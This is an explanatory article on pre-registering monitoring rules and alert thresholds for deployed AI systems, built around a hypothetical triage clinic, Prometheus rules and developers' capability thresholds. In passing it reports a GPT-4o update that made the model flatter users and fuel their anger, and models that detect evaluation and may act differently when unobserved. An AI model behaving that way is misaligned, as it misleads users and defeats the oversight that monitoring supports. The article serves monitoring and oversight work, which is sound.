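# Pre-registration of monitoring rules and alert thresholds for deployed AI systems

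## Monitoring a deployed AI system, and what it means to register a rule in advance

Pre-registering a monitoring rule means writing down, before the data arrive, which measurement of a running AI system will count as a warning and at what value, and leaving a dated copy where someone other than the author can check it. The practice borrows from engineers, who monitor running software and set alarms on it, and from researchers in many fields, who commit to an analysis before they see their results.

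Rao, Keller and colleagues (2026) use "monitoring" to mean any measurement of a system that is at least partly in operation. Their report for the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), *Challenges to the Monitoring of Deployed AI Systems*, draws on three workshops and a review of 87 papers. Its six categories of monitoring include checks on whether the system still works as intended, on its security and legal compliance, and on its large-scale effects on people.

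### Why tests before release leave the matter open

Testing a model before release is useful, but Rao and colleagues give several reasons why it does not settle how the system will behave in use. Testers work mostly in controlled settings, which leave out much of the variety of real users. A generative model can respond differently to the same input, so one good answer is weak evidence that the next will be good. Some models have also detected that they were being evaluated, so they may behave differently when they are not.

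A system can catch far more hazards in scripted tests than in real messages. *AI safety evaluation in an underrepresented population* (Basu, Patel and colleagues, 2026) compared thirteen systems on 2,000 real text messages from patients on Medicaid, the US public insurance programme for people on low incomes. Physicians had marked 165 of the messages as hazards. OpenAI's GPT-5.5, given similar labelled messages as examples, caught all 27 hazards in a separate set of 41 cases scripted by physicians, but only 43 of the 165 (26%) in the real messages. Without the examples, it caught 85% of the scripted hazards and 32% of the real ones. A developer choosing between the two versions by their scripted scores would have picked the one with examples, which did no better on real messages and may have done worse.

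Forty-one cases is a small set, and several of the authors work for the company Waymark, but chance is unlikely to explain a gap this wide. A score of 27 out of 27 would be unlikely if the true rate were much below 88%, while the study's 95% interval for the real messages runs from 20% to 33%.

Operators also change systems after release. OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) describes an update to GPT-4o, a model in ChatGPT, that made it sycophantic. The updated model flattered users, validated their doubts and fuelled their anger. OpenAI had no deployment evaluation that tracked sycophancy. Its prepared tests had generally looked good, and so had a trial of the new version with a small number of users. Some expert testers felt the model's behaviour was slightly off, but OpenAI launched it anyway. The company finished the rollout on 25 April 2025. Within two days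 it saw from early usage and user feedback that something was wrong, and on 28 April it began a full rollback.

A weekend of real use exposed what the tests had missed, which is an argument for monitoring. But monitoring helps only if somebody measures the thing that goes wrong. An alert on falling user ratings would probably not have fired in this case, since the users in the trial liked the new version.

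### From a measurement to a response

A hypothetical clinic uses a model to sort patients' text messages as urgent or routine. Staff check 200 messages a day and normally find that the model has sorted four of them, or 2%, wrongly. *Natural language processing system for rapid detection and intervention* describes a real system that picks out crisis messages for a national telehealth provider. Before it was deployed, a message took nine hours to reach a crisis specialist; afterwards, the daily median was between 8 and 13 minutes.

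The metric is the quantity being monitored, here the share of the day's checked messages that the model sorted wrongly. The baseline is the reference value staff compare it with, here 2%. The threshold is the value at which the rule's condition is met; suppose the clinic picks 4%, or eight errors in 200. An alert rule combines these into one written condition that triggers an alert when met. It may add a persistence window, which is how long the condition must hold before the alert fires. The response to an alert is for someone to read the misplaced messages, look for a cause and decide whether nurses should read every message until the model works again.

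*Monitoring the performance of machine learning algorithms that induce feedback loops* (Feng, Subbaswamy and colleagues, 2023) takes the formal version from statistical process control, a set of methods for detecting when a process has stopped behaving as expected. A chart statistic C(t) summarises the data at time t, and an alarm fires the first time it exceeds a control limit h(t). A quality assurance team then investigates and chooses a correction. Not every organisation has planned this step; one participant in the NIST workshops found it unclear "what the plan is for when an anomaly is detected".

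Even setting a baseline takes work. Participants in the same workshops asked whether anyone had established performance baselines, and Rao and colleagues list baselines and the "deviation thresholds" that would trigger a review among the gaps in current practice. When the telehealth system was tested on past messages, 35% of the messages it flagged were real crises. In a later month, with 102,471 messages, the figure was 66%. If an operator had used 35% as its baseline and set an alert for any fall below it, the share of correct flags could have dropped from 66% to 35% without triggering the alert.

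A single error rate can also hide the errors that matter most. About 8% of the messages in the Medicaid study were hazards. If the clinic's patients are similar, about 16 of 200 messages are urgent, and four errors a day could mean that the model misses a quarter of the urgent messages.

### Drift, ground truth, false alerts and detection delay

Drift is a change over time in a system's inputs, or in the relation between inputs and correct answers. If the clinic takes over a practice with much older patients, the messages change. If a new medical guideline makes a routine symptom urgent, the right answers change even though the messages stay the same. *Statistically Valid Post-Deployment Monitoring Should Be Standard for AI-Based Digital Health* (Dolin, Li and colleagues, 2025) calls the first covariate shift and the second concept drift. It adds label shift, a change in how common each answer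 is, as when flu season raises the number of people who are ill.

Drift does not always do harm, so Dolin and colleagues propose separate tests for drift and harm. The first checks whether the data have changed. The second compares the model's performance at the start, M₀, with its performance now, M₁, and reports a problem only if M₀ − M₁ > τ, where τ is the largest drop the operator will tolerate. With a starting accuracy of 98% and a τ of two percentage points, the clinic would look for evidence that accuracy had fallen below 96%. Their argument covers only models that predict or classify, not generative ones.

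The performance test needs ground truth, the correct answer against which staff score an output. For the clinic, this is whether the message was urgent. Dolin and colleagues point out that ground truth is often late, expensive or missing. It can also be a matter of judgement. Basu and colleagues had three physicians read every message independently and took the majority view, with a senior physician settling any cases left unresolved. The physicians' agreement on whether a message was a hazard was good but imperfect (0.82 on a scale where 0 is chance agreement and 1 is complete agreement).

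Using a model can also distort measurements of its accuracy. Feng and colleagues give the example of a model that predicts which patients will soon be back in hospital. Clinicians who trust it arrange follow-up appointments for the patients at highest risk. Some of those patients stay well as a result, which makes the model's correct warnings look like mistakes. The clinic would have the same problem if it waited to see which patients fell ill, and its staff partly avoid this by judging the message itself.

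A false alert is one that fires when the system has not changed in the way the rule is meant to detect. If the true error rate is 2%, a daily sample of 200 messages will contain eight or more errors by chance on about one day in twenty. A clinic that reacts whenever the daily rate reaches 4% should therefore expect a false alert roughly every three weeks. *Open Problems in AI Incident Governance* (2026) recommends that operators write down how many false alerts and how many misses they will tolerate, and keep a count of both.

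Detection delay is the time between a harmful change and the alert it causes. If the error rate at the clinic doubles on Monday and the alert fires on Thursday, the delay is three days. Anthropic's *An update on recent Claude Code quality reports* describes a real case. On 26 March 2026 the company shipped a change to its coding assistant with a bug that made the model keep discarding its own earlier reasoning, and it fixed the bug on 10 April. Those fifteen days include the time taken to repair the bug, so the detection delay was shorter. Two other changes, one in force from 4 March to 7 April and the other from 16 to 20 April, also lowered quality. When the first complaints came in, Anthropic could not easily tell them from the normal variation in user feedback, and its internal evaluations did not initially reproduce the problems.

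A lower alert threshold shortens the delay in detecting problems but causes more false alerts, so whoever sets the threshold is choosing which mistake to prefer.

### Pre-registration as research adopted it

People who analyse data choose which outcome to report, which cases to drop, and when to stop collecting. A researcher who makes these choices after seeing the results can, even in good faith, keep changing them until she finds something. If she tests twenty independent outcomes with no real effects, using a 5% significance threshold, she has a 64% chance of at least one false positive. Wu (2026), in *Mechanizing the User's Eye*, attributes the problem to analytic flexibility combined with motivated reasoning. The remedy, pre-registration, is to commit to the hypotheses and the analysis before observing the data. Some venues also review a study's protocol before any results exist, and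 Wu notes that MSR, a software engineering conference, has run such a track since 2020. How well pre-registration works is a separate empirical question.

Pre-registration lets readers see when people have departed from the plan, though it does not stop them from doing so. Basu and colleagues registered a protocol naming six primary systems and 15 comparisons between them. They ended up with 13 systems and 78 comparisons, and reported the change under a heading for deviations. They did not change the main outcome measure or the performance targets.

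The operator of a running system has the same freedom as the researcher. Suppose the clinic's error rate stands at 4.5% for three days. One person suggests leaving out the messages from the new practice, another wants to average over the month, and a third thinks the 4% threshold was always too strict. Any of them may be right, but nobody would have made these suggestions if the rate had been 1.5%.

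Wu applied pre-registration to a monitor in a working AI system. Wu found no earlier report of a production monitor deployed under an explicit pre-registration protocol, but claims only that the practice is uncommon.

### Four properties that can come apart

When an organisation says it has "a rule", it may mean that the rule exists, that someone wrote it before the data came in, that others can check its date, or that software carries it out. A rule can have one of these properties without the next.

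A monitoring rule can be fixed and still have been written after the data used to test it. Wu's monitor reads the output of an AI agent system and looks for text that seems fine but hides an internal error. Wu drew its five fixed rules from records of past incidents, then tested them on six cases from that same history. The rules caught all six, but they caught none of four further cases for which nobody had designed a rule. Anyone who saw only the first result would have badly misjudged the monitor, but Wu reports both and fairly describes it as a check against the return of known failures.

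A pre-specified rule is set before the data it applies to, but outsiders may have no way to verify that. If the clinic's manager writes "4%" in a notebook in March and applies it to the messages of May, only the manager knows that the figure came first. Wu's protocol for judging the monitor's live period is close to this, because nobody outside the team reviewed it. According to the preprint's abstract, the team froze the protocol before the live period opened. The body gives the date as 31 July 2026, several days after the period had begun, and claims only that nobody had yet read the data. There may be an innocent explanation, but readers have to take Wu's word for what the team had looked at by then, and the preprint's public repository could at best establish when a text existed.

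Pre-registration proper requires a date that others can check, but a rule with such a date may still not run. Suppose the clinic files its rule with an outside safety board on 1 March. If a member of staff has to work out the error rate by hand each evening, a busy August may pass without anyone doing so. Software can also fail to apply a rule. Wu's monitor began in shadow mode, recording verdicts without triggering anything. It then moved to enforcing mode, where its verdicts were supposed to affect quality scores. On the first day of enforcing mode, the reports were labelled as enforcing, but the scores were the same as shadow mode would have given, because the code added the verdicts after assembling the material for scoring. An audit that day found the fault.

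Automatic execution of a rule does not show that anyone committed to it in advance. An engineer can look at Monday's figures on Tuesday morning and raise the threshold from 4% to 6%, and the software will correctly apply 6% from then on.

### Alert thresholds and capability thresholds

In AI safety, "threshold" often means a capability threshold rather than an alert threshold. A capability threshold is a level of ability, for instance at carrying out cyberattacks or helping to create biological weapons, and developers compare a model's test results against it, typically before release. OpenAI says it does this kind of check on models that may be at the frontier, examining whether the release might be able to cause severe harm.

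An alert threshold applies to repeated measurements of a system in use. The clinic's model can cross it without changing itself, because the patients or the guidelines have changed. A capability threshold concerns what a model can do, so a model can cross it in a laboratory before it has any users or has harmed anyone. Crossing a capability threshold affects whether to release the model and with what safeguards, whereas an alert prompts someone to investigate what has happened.

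Some standards for test results measure competence rather than dangerous abilities. Basu and colleagues decided in advance that a system fit to work without a physician should catch at least 80% of hazards and correctly clear at least 80% of harmless messages. No system or combination met both requirements. They applied this standard to one fixed set of messages. It would become an alert threshold only if an operator kept measuring the same two rates in daily use and wrote down what would happen when either fell below 80%.

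The GPT-4o update showed that passing one kind of check gives little assurance about another. OpenAI's review process included tests for severe risks, but the model went wrong in a way those tests did not cover. A developer that publishes its capability thresholds has made a commitment about release, but publishing them does not set any alert rules for the system once people are using it.

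## The parts of an alert rule

Suppose the clinic's manager announces that staff will step in if "the error rate goes above 4%". Two engineers could follow that rule in good faith and build monitors that give different results for the same day. One might count spam among the messages while the other leaves it out. One might treat exactly 4% as an alert, or treat a day on which nobody checked anything as a day without errors. Because the rule doesn't specify these choices, someone can make them later, after seeing the figures.

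No established standard lists everything a registered rule should contain. Monitoring software has well-developed fields for thresholds and timing, while governance documents cover versions and approval more fully, so a full list has to draw on both.

### What the metric has to settle

An alert rule that uses an error rate needs to specify which messages the rate covers. If staff draw their 200 messages at random from everything patients sent that day, the rate describes the model's work as a whole. If they check the messages that somebody complained about, the rate will be far higher, and a rate of 4% will mean something different.

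The retailer Target faced this problem with MOSS, which monitors the product recommendations on its website. A language model scores the relevance of each pair of products from 1 to 10, and MOSS flags pairs that score 3 or less. Nesen, Kanmanth Reddy and colleagues (2026) explain in *MOSS* that the monitor samples popular products more often than obscure ones, so its averages do not describe the whole catalogue. In one run over 1,773 pairs, it flagged 13.0% of the suggested substitutes but 38.5% of the "bundles", products that people typically buy together. If a later run contained a higher proportion of bundles, the overall flagged share would rise even if no recommendation had got worse. The monitor's drift checks therefore track each kind of recommendation separately, and the clinic might likewise keep a separate count for each practice it serves.

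The rule also has to specify whose labels count. To test MOSS, two expert reviewers independently labelled 498 pairs as good or bad recommendations. They agreed on 85%, and a third expert settled the disagreements. If two nurses at the clinic disagreed as often, they would differ on about 29 of the 200 messages each day. Eight errors are enough to reach the threshold, so whoever settled those disagreements could decide whether the alert fired.

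When software does the judging, its version is part of the metric too. Nesen and colleagues changed the instructions to their judge, OpenAI's o3, but kept the cut-off at a score of 3. On almost the same set of pairs, the share of all pairs flagged fell from 24.1% to 20.3%, and the share of bad pairs flagged fell from 75% to 58%. The team reports the change and gives its reasons, one being that staff could not have kept up with the earlier volume of alerts. But a rule that recorded only "a score of 3 or less" would not show that anything had changed.

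The rule also needs a minimum sample size, below which the clinic takes no reading. Suppose staff are short of time one day and check only 50 messages. If the rule requires more than eight errors, the model would have to get at least 18% of the messages wrong to meet the condition, so the monitor would miss all but a large increase in errors. If the rule uses the error rate instead, three errors are enough, since 3 in 50 is 6%. With a true error rate of 2%, that would happen by chance on about one such day in thirteen.

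An alert rule also needs to state whether late corrections change past counts. A doctor may discover on Thursday that one of Monday's messages was urgent after all. If the rule leaves open whether Monday's count changes, staff could keep revising old counts until a run of bad days disappeared.

### The threshold rule as a tuple

Serykh (2026), in *Alert-Preserving Lossy Compression of Monitoring Time Series*, gives a compact formal definition. The paper is about shrinking stored monitoring data without changing any alert, so it has to say exactly what an alert depends on. A threshold rule is a tuple of six parts:

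R = (F, w, ⋈, θ, d_hold, d_keep)

- F, the aggregate, turns the measurements in a time window into one number, such as their sum, average or maximum.
- w, the range, is the length of that window.
- ⋈, the comparison, is one of >, ≥, < and ≤.
- θ is the threshold.
- d_hold, the hold duration, is the persistence window.
- d_keep, the keep duration, is how long a firing alert goes on firing after the condition has become false.

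At each check, the condition is true if the window contains at least one measurement and the comparison "aggregate ⋈ θ" holds. Otherwise it is false.

Suppose the clinic's staff record a 1 for each message the model sorted wrongly and a 0 for each it sorted correctly. The sum over 24 hours is then the number of errors that day. With one check each evening, "more than 8 errors on three successive days" becomes R = (sum, 24 h, >, 8, 48 h, 0).

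The comparison sign changes how often the alert fires. When the clinic's model is working normally, a rule set at "4% or above" (eight or more errors) fires by chance about one day in twenty, while a rule set at "above 4%" (more than eight errors) does so about one day in fifty.

A threshold's direction and units can also be misread. *Policy Cards* (Mavračić, 2025) proposes a machine-readable file that sets out what an AI agent may do and how its operator will monitor it. The example for a bank's payments agent has a target of 0.01 for the share of payment attempts that break policy and a target of 95 for the percentage of escalated cases that staff handle on time. The first is a ceiling written as a fraction and the second is a floor written as a percentage, but the paper prints neither with a comparison sign. A reader will probably guess right, but a programmer who compares a rate stored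 as 0.05 with a threshold of 4, meant as a percentage, has built an alert that can never fire.

The range and the hold duration are also easy to confuse. A long range averages bad days together with good ones, while a hold duration requires every check to be bad. If the clinic had three days in a row with ten errors each and 27 days with four, its error rate over the 30 days would be 2.3%. That is well below 4%, so a rule with a 30-day range and a 4% threshold would not fire, but the rule above would fire on the third bad day.

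### Inactive, Pending and Firing

A hold duration means that the monitor has to remember earlier checks. Prometheus, an open-source monitoring program, does this with three states, which Serykh restates as an automaton, a machine that moves between states by fixed steps. It starts in Inactive and has two timers, a for the time the condition became true and b for the time a firing alert's condition became false. At each check, t, it does the following in order:

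1. If the condition is true, it empties b. If the state is Inactive, it moves to Pending and sets a to t.
2. If the condition is false and the state is Firing, it sets b to t unless b already has a value, and stays in Firing while t − b < d_keep. In any other case of a false condition, or if d_keep is zero, it moves to Inactive and empties b.
3. If the state is Pending and t − a ≥ d_hold, it moves to Firing.

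The table below runs the clinic's rule over eleven days, first with no keep duration and then with one of 24 hours.

| Day | Errors in 200 | More than 8? | State, d_keep = 0 | State, d_keep = 24 h |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 5 | no | Inactive | Inactive |
| 2 | 9 | yes | Pending | Pending |
| 3 | 11 | yes | Pending | Pending |
| 4 | 8 | no | Inactive | Inactive |
| 5 | 9 | yes | Pending | Pending |
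| 6 | 10 | yes | Pending | Pending |
| 7 | 12 | yes | Firing | Firing |
| 8 | 8 | no | Inactive | Firing |
| 9 | 10 | yes | Pending | Firing |
| 10 | 6 | no | Inactive | Firing |
| 11 | 5 | no | Inactive | Inactive |

On day 2 the condition becomes true and the clock starts. On day 4 there are exactly eight errors, so the condition is false and the clock resets, although the model got 4.7% of the messages wrong over days 2 to 4. The clock starts again on day 5 and reaches 48 hours on day 7, when the alert fires.

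The hold is 48 hours because three daily checks span two days. Reading "three days" as 72 hours would require a fourth bad day, and the alert would never fire in this series. With a 48-hour hold, if the check on day 7 ran even a minute early, only 47 hours and 59 minutes would have passed and the alert would stay in Pending. A 36-hour hold avoids this because it ends between the second and third checks.

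This assumes one check a day, but the tuple does not include a schedule. Suppose the software checks every minute instead, using the latest daily count until the next one arrives. Two bad counts would then keep the condition true for 48 hours, and the alert could fire before the third count came in. A registered rule should therefore state how often the check runs or give its persistence window as a number of readings.

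Google's *Alerting on SLOs*, a chapter on reliability targets for online services, describes two weaknesses of hold durations. First, one good reading resets the clock, so a metric that keeps moving back and forth across the threshold may never trigger an alert. The clinic could repeatedly see 30, 30 and then 8 errors without the rule firing. Second, the delay is the same however severe the problem is. In Google's example, a service with a one-hour hold alerts after an hour whether 0.2% or 100% of requests are failing. In that hour, a complete failure uses up 140% of the errors allowed in 30 days. Even if the clinic's model sorted every message wrongly, the rule would not fire until the third day.

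### A day without data

If nobody checks any messages, the window is empty, so Prometheus returns no value and Serykh's condition is false. A broken data feed therefore looks the same as a day without errors. If the rule has no keep duration, the first empty day also moves a firing alert to Inactive, just as fixing the model would.

Robust Perception's *Alerting on numbers being too big or small is easy with Prometheus* shows how an alert can fail when its data are missing. An engineer sets an alert for when fewer than half of a group of servers respond. If the servers disappear from the list that Prometheus monitors, there is nothing to average, so the rule returns nothing and no alert fires. The remedy is a second rule using the function absent(), which returns 1 when the expected data do not exist. In the example, this second rule fires after the data have been missing for ten minutes.

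In Prometheus, absent() returns nothing if any matching series is present. If two practices sent the clinic their figures under one name and one feed died, the absence rule would not fire because the other feed would still be present. Robust Perception points out that Prometheus cannot determine which data ought to exist, so engineers have to write a separate absence rule for each source. They also forget to do so, or mistype the name. An add-on called the *Absent Metrics Operator* automatically generates an absence rule for each alert rule. The resulting alert includes the name of the original alert and a warning that the original "may not fire as intended".

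Other monitoring programs make different choices. Grafana Labs' *Alert rule evaluation* lists missing data and errors, as well as crossed thresholds, as conditions for an alert. If the clinic moved a rule from one program to the other without changing any numbers, the rule could behave differently on the first day with no data.

The clinic also needs to decide whether a day without a reading breaks a run of bad days. Suppose it records nine errors on the first day, takes no reading on the second, then records ten errors on the third and twelve on the fourth. In Serykh's automaton, the missing day restarts the count, so the alert cannot fire before the fifth day. If the clinic skips the missing day instead, twelve is the third bad reading in a row and the alert fires on the fourth day. Skipping seems better, because otherwise a busy or reluctant team could postpone an alert by not checking.

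### When the alert clears

If an alert clears as soon as its condition stops being true, a metric close to the threshold will switch it on and off, which is known as flapping. Suppose the clinic's true error rate has doubled to 4% and nobody has repaired anything. A sample of 200 will contain eight errors or fewer on about 59% of days, so a firing alert is more likely than not to clear the next day.

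The usual answer is hysteresis, which uses one level to fire an alert and a safer level to clear it. Grafana Labs' *Set the alert condition and recovery* gives the example of an alert that fires when an error rate rises above 5% and clears only when it drops below 3%. Elastic's *Recovery condition settings for Kibana Universal Alerting* gives the example of an alert that fires when processor load rises above 90% and clears when it drops below 70%.

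Elastic's software can also delay clearing until the metric has looked healthy for a set time or number of checks. The documentation recommends a separate clearing level to prevent flapping, because one bad reading during a delay returns the alert to its active state. A third option, leaving an alert open until a person closes it, suits a suspected security breach, where the investigation may continue after the suspicious activity stops.

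The clinic could combine a lower level with a delay by clearing its alert after three successive daily readings of six errors or fewer. If the error rate were still 4%, a given run of three days would meet this condition about 3% of the time. If the rate were back to its normal 2%, the run would meet it about 71% of the time. Some alerts would stay open a few days longer than necessary, which would take up some nursing time.

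A keep duration is cruder because it has no second level. In the last column of the table, it kept the alert firing through day 8, but it would have done so even if that day's count had been zero. The timer's starting point also needs care. The Prometheus documentation, *Alerting rules*, says the alert keeps firing for the chosen time after the condition "was last met". In Serykh's version, which follows the program's code, the timer starts at the first check that finds the condition false. The difference is negligible with a check every minute, but with daily checks the later start keeps the alert firing for an extra day.

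### Warning and critical levels

A rule that waits three days before alerting needs a second rule for sudden failures. *Establish monitoring framework*, from Australia's Digital Transformation Agency, tells government agencies to define severity levels for alerts about AI systems, set thresholds or other triggers for each level, and decide whom to alert and how. Its alerting requirements do not mention persistence windows, rule versions or approvers.

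Nesen and colleagues publish numbers for MOSS, which runs every four hours. Two drift checks compare its results with its own recent history. Each check uses the average relevance score and the share of pairs flagged, either of which is enough to trigger an alert.

| Check | What it compares | Warning | Critical |
|---|---|---|---|
| Abrupt drift | Current run with the past 7 days | Score down 1.5 points, or flagged share up 15 percentage points | Score down 2.5 points, or flagged share up 25 percentage points |
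| Gradual drift | Past 7 days with the past 30 days | Score down 1.0 point, or flagged share up 10 percentage points | Score down 2.0 points, or flagged share up 20 percentage points |

A sudden rise of 2.0 points in the score also triggers an alert, since it is more likely to come from faulty data than from better recommendations. MOSS sends no drift alerts until it has three days of history, because the first few runs make a poor baseline.

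The team describes the thresholds as initial heuristics, chosen by the operators to balance sensitivity against alert fatigue, and has not yet measured their false-alert rates or detection delays. The score checks can also miss a slow decline, because both of their baselines are moving averages. If the average score fell by 0.08 of a point each day, it would lose 2.4 points in a month. But the 7-day average would be only about 0.9 below the 30-day average, and the current run would be about 0.3 below the 7-day average, so neither score check would fire. The check on the flagged share might still detect the decline. A registered rule can avoid this problem by fixing its baseline as a number, or as the average over a stated period, so that a slow decline doesn't lower the baseline too.

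For the clinic, a critical rule might fire after a single day with more than 20 errors, or 10%. It would have its own entry in the register because its timing and response differ.

### Identifier, version, authorisation and response

An alert history is hard to interpret if the rule behind it can change under the same name. Prometheus records each pending or firing alert with its name, its state and any labels the engineer has added, but by default it does not include the threshold. If somebody raised the clinic's threshold from 8 to 12 in April, the record would show fewer alerts afterwards, which might look like an improvement in the model. Adding a label with the rule's version number would show when the rule changed.

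The metric's definition can also change while the rule stays the same. *REGAL* (Agrawal, 2026) warns that a company may redefine a metric without updating the documentation, leading people to misinterpret it in ways that are hard to audit. It proposes a registry that gives each metric a stable identifier, a description and the function that retrieves its value. The software generates its tools and their documentation from that entry. REGAL is a prototype for AI agents that answer questions about company data, but an alert rule could refer to a metric in the same way, by identifier and version.

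The authorisation entry should name the role that approved the rule, the person who held that role, the date, the reason and the exact version. If it is blank, nobody can tell whether the change from 8 to 12 was a decision or a typing error. Mavračić's format applies the same idea to temporary exceptions, which need an approver, a justification and an expiry time. In an example for a medical triage assistant, a remote clinic can override a rule for 12 hours if two people approve.

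The registered response should name a person, an action and a deadline, because "investigate" alone commits nobody to anything. It should also say how staff will record the outcome, because people can disagree about whether an alert was right. In one review, experts judged 98 of 116 alerts (84%) about individual product pairs from MOSS worth acting on, but only 65 of the 116 (56%) met the strict definition of a bad match that Nesen and colleagues used in their benchmark. The share of alerts counted as correct therefore depends on which standard the organisation registers.

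### A Prometheus rule and a Policy Card

Prometheus and Policy Cards both put rules into files that software can process, but they come from different trades. For the clinic, a Prometheus rule could look like this:

```
- alert: TriageErrorsHigh
  expr: triage_errors_daily > 8
  for: 49h
  keep_firing_for: 24h
  labels:
    severity: warning
    rule_version: "1.0"
  annotations:
    summary: More than 8 errors in 200 on three successive days
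```

Here the clinic publishes one count each evening, and Prometheus checks it repeatedly until the next one replaces it. The `for` line sets a hold of 49 hours, so the alert fires only after three consecutive counts are above 8 and the third has been in place for an hour. According to the Prometheus documentation, the `for` line is optional, and without it the alert fires at the first check that meets the condition. The annotations can include a link to instructions for staff. A separate program, Alertmanager, sends the notifications and can silence them, so an alert may fire without anyone being notified.

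A Policy Card covers much more than alerts. Mavračić's card for the medical triage assistant forbids it to diagnose or prescribe, and requires it to pass a case to a human if any vital signs are missing. Its monitoring section lists detectors with thresholds, such as a confidence score below 0.8 or an intake that takes longer than 300 seconds. It also sets 30-day performance targets, such as having clinicians judge 90% of the assistant's escalations warranted. The card sets a log retention period of 365 days and requires a review every 14 days. A validator rejects cards that lack a required section or contain an undefined property.

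The validator checks the form of a card but does not ensure that its numbers are well defined. One detector, BiasDrift, fires at 0.1 or above, but the paper does not say which groups of patients it compares or over what period. An auditor could confirm that 0.1 was the registered threshold but would not know how to calculate the value to compare with it.

| Part | Prometheus rule | Policy Card, as Mavračić's paper describes it |
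|---|---|---|
| Identifier | Alert name | Card name, with identifiers for action rules and performance targets |
| Version | No field, though a label can hold one | Required |
| Metric | An expression over stored data | A named detector or performance target |
| Threshold and comparison | Both in the expression | Both for detectors; targets appear without a comparison sign |
| Persistence window | `for` | None shown; targets have a 30-day measuring window |
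| Clearing | First check at which the condition is false, or later with `keep_firing_for` | None shown |
| Missing data | Needs a second rule | Missing vital signs escalate a single case; nothing shown for a failed data feed |
| Authorisation | No field | Approvals under change management |
| Response | A severity label and a link to instructions | Escalation, review and a plan for backing out |

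The two forms work together fairly well. An organisation could put the timing in a Prometheus rule and the approval in a card, and have each cite the other's version. It would still have to write down a separate clearing level and how to treat missing data, because neither form has a field for them.

### A register entry for the clinic

The illustrative entry below uses the threshold of 8 and the three-day persistence window from the running example. Its other details fill the gaps described above.

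| Part | Entry |
|---|---|
| Identifier and version | TRIAGE-ERR-01, version 1.0, in force from 1 March 2027 |
| System | Message-sorting model, release 3.2. A new release requires a new version of this entry, even if no number changes. |
| Metric | Number of messages sorted wrongly among 200 drawn at random from all patient messages received in the 24 hours to noon, spam included |
| Ground truth | Two nurses label each message without seeing the model's answer, and the duty physician settles disagreements. Labels are final for this rule at 18:00. Staff log later corrections, but the day's count stands. |
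| Baseline | 4 errors in 200 (2%), the average for January 2027; fixed for this version |
| Threshold and comparison | More than 8 errors (9 or more) |
| Schedule and persistence window | One check a day at 18:05; the alert fires on the third successive reading that meets the condition |
| Missing data | Fewer than 200 labelled messages at 18:00 means no reading. That day neither adds to a run nor resets it, and rule TRIAGE-DATA-01 alerts the duty manager the same evening. Three days without a reading in any seven count as an alert under this rule. |
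| Severity | Warning. The critical rule, TRIAGE-ERR-02, fires after one day with more than 20 errors. |
| Response | The duty manager acknowledges the alert within one hour. From then until it clears, nurses read every message that the model marks as routine. Within one working day, a nurse and an engineer read all the wrongly sorted messages and log a cause, or log that they found none. |
| Clearing | 6 errors or fewer on three successive readings |
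| Authorisation | Approved by the clinical safety lead, by name, on 20 February 2027, with reasons attached. Any change requires a new version, and earlier versions stay readable. |
| Dated copy | Lodged with the outside safety board on 22 February 2027 |

Over the eleven days in the earlier table, this rule would fire on day 7. It would still be firing on day 11, because only the last two readings are at six or below. A third such reading on day 12 would clear the alert.

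## The argument for fixing rules before the data arrive

The clinic's register entry takes away choices that the duty manager might want on a bad day. The argument for accepting that has four premises:

1. People who run a system have a stake in whether an alert fires.
2. If the rule is still open when the data arrive, they can settle it to suit the data, often without noticing.
3. Fixing and dating the rule beforehand removes that choice, or makes its use visible.
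4. The gain is worth more than the flexibility it costs.

There is little direct evidence about alert rules. The closest comparison is with frontier AI developers, the companies that build the most capable models. Several have published capability thresholds and later revised them. Those thresholds govern bigger decisions than the clinic's and are harder to measure, so the comparison is useful but inexact. There is a longer record in medicine and psychology, where researchers have registered studies for years and others have checked whether they kept to their plans.

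### Who pays when an alert fires

Under the clinic's rule, an alert means that nurses must read every message the model marks as routine. If there are 2,000 of those a day and each takes 20 seconds, the duty manager has to find about eleven hours of nursing time a day. A missed alert makes no extra work for the manager that day, but it may seriously harm a patient, perhaps weeks later and perhaps without anyone tracing the harm to the model.

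The sums are larger for a frontier developer. OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) reports that tighter security in its research systems brought "great cost and delays to frontier research". It also puts the overhead of the company's new monitoring at roughly 20% of the computing power being monitored. Rosenbacke, Rosenbacke and colleagues (2026), in *Who Can Say No?*, cite an estimate that Anthropic entered computing agreements worth up to $517 billion in the eleven months to August 2026. A company with commitments that large loses a lot when it pauses its work.

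Anthropic has acknowledged that a threshold can give a company a reason not to report crossing it. Its Responsible Scaling Policy is a voluntary framework that links a model's capabilities to the safeguards the company should have in place. Williams and Freund report in *Anthropic's RSP v3.0* that the company rewrote the policy in 2026 partly because crossing a higher threshold would have triggered very costly safeguards or even a pause, which gave Anthropic an incentive not to declare that a model had crossed it.

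Operators also have reasons to want an alert. They don't want to harm patients or attract bad press, and a nurse who dislikes the model may be pleased to see it fail. A fixed rule guards against her bias as well as the manager's. Having a stake in the result also doesn't determine what an operator will decide. Anthropic (2026) says that when it could not tell whether a model had passed a threshold, it added the safeguards as a precaution. So the first premise holds in a modest form, which is that the incentives exist and matter most in close cases.

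### What people can do with an open rule

Even a little discretion in counting errors can prevent an alert. Suppose the clinic's true error rate has tripled to 6%. A sample of 200 will contain more than eight errors on about 85% of days, and any given run of three days will meet the rule's condition about 62% of the time. Now suppose that staff review each day's list and exclude two errors as borderline. The chance for a run of three days falls to about 29%. The nurses might disagree about far more than two messages a day, so each exclusion could be defensible, and staff could make them all without feeling that they had changed the rule.

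It is harder to show that people behave like this. Anthropic's changes to its own thresholds are the best documented of any developer's, partly because the company keeps a public log of them.

The policy's ASL-3 safeguards cover misuse of a model and theft of its weights, the numbers that make up a trained model. Earlier wording of the security standard explicitly excluded only "highly sophisticated state-compromised insiders", so Anthropic did not have to be able to stop them from stealing the weights. Version 2.2, which took effect on 14 May 2025, excluded all sophisticated insiders and all state-compromised ones. It counted insiders as sophisticated if they had persistent access to systems that process model weights or could request temporary access. Eight days after version 2.2 took effect, Anthropic announced that ASL-3 safeguards were in place.

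The change log in Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* gives the reasons. The biological and chemical weapons threat behind the standard involved large numbers of people using an unguarded model. They were more likely to get such a model by defeating its safeguards with a universal jailbreak than by stealing it. Few employees could have stolen the weights. The threat from models that automate AI research mostly involved a model sabotaging work inside the company, which does not require theft.

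Those reasons may be right, but none of them depends on anything that happened in May, and the log contains no explanation for the timing. Outsiders cannot tell whether Anthropic already met the older standard. If it did, the change made little practical difference. If it did not, the company changed the standard just before it had to vouch for its compliance. Late changes can also have an innocent explanation, since people often understand a standard best when they are about to apply it.

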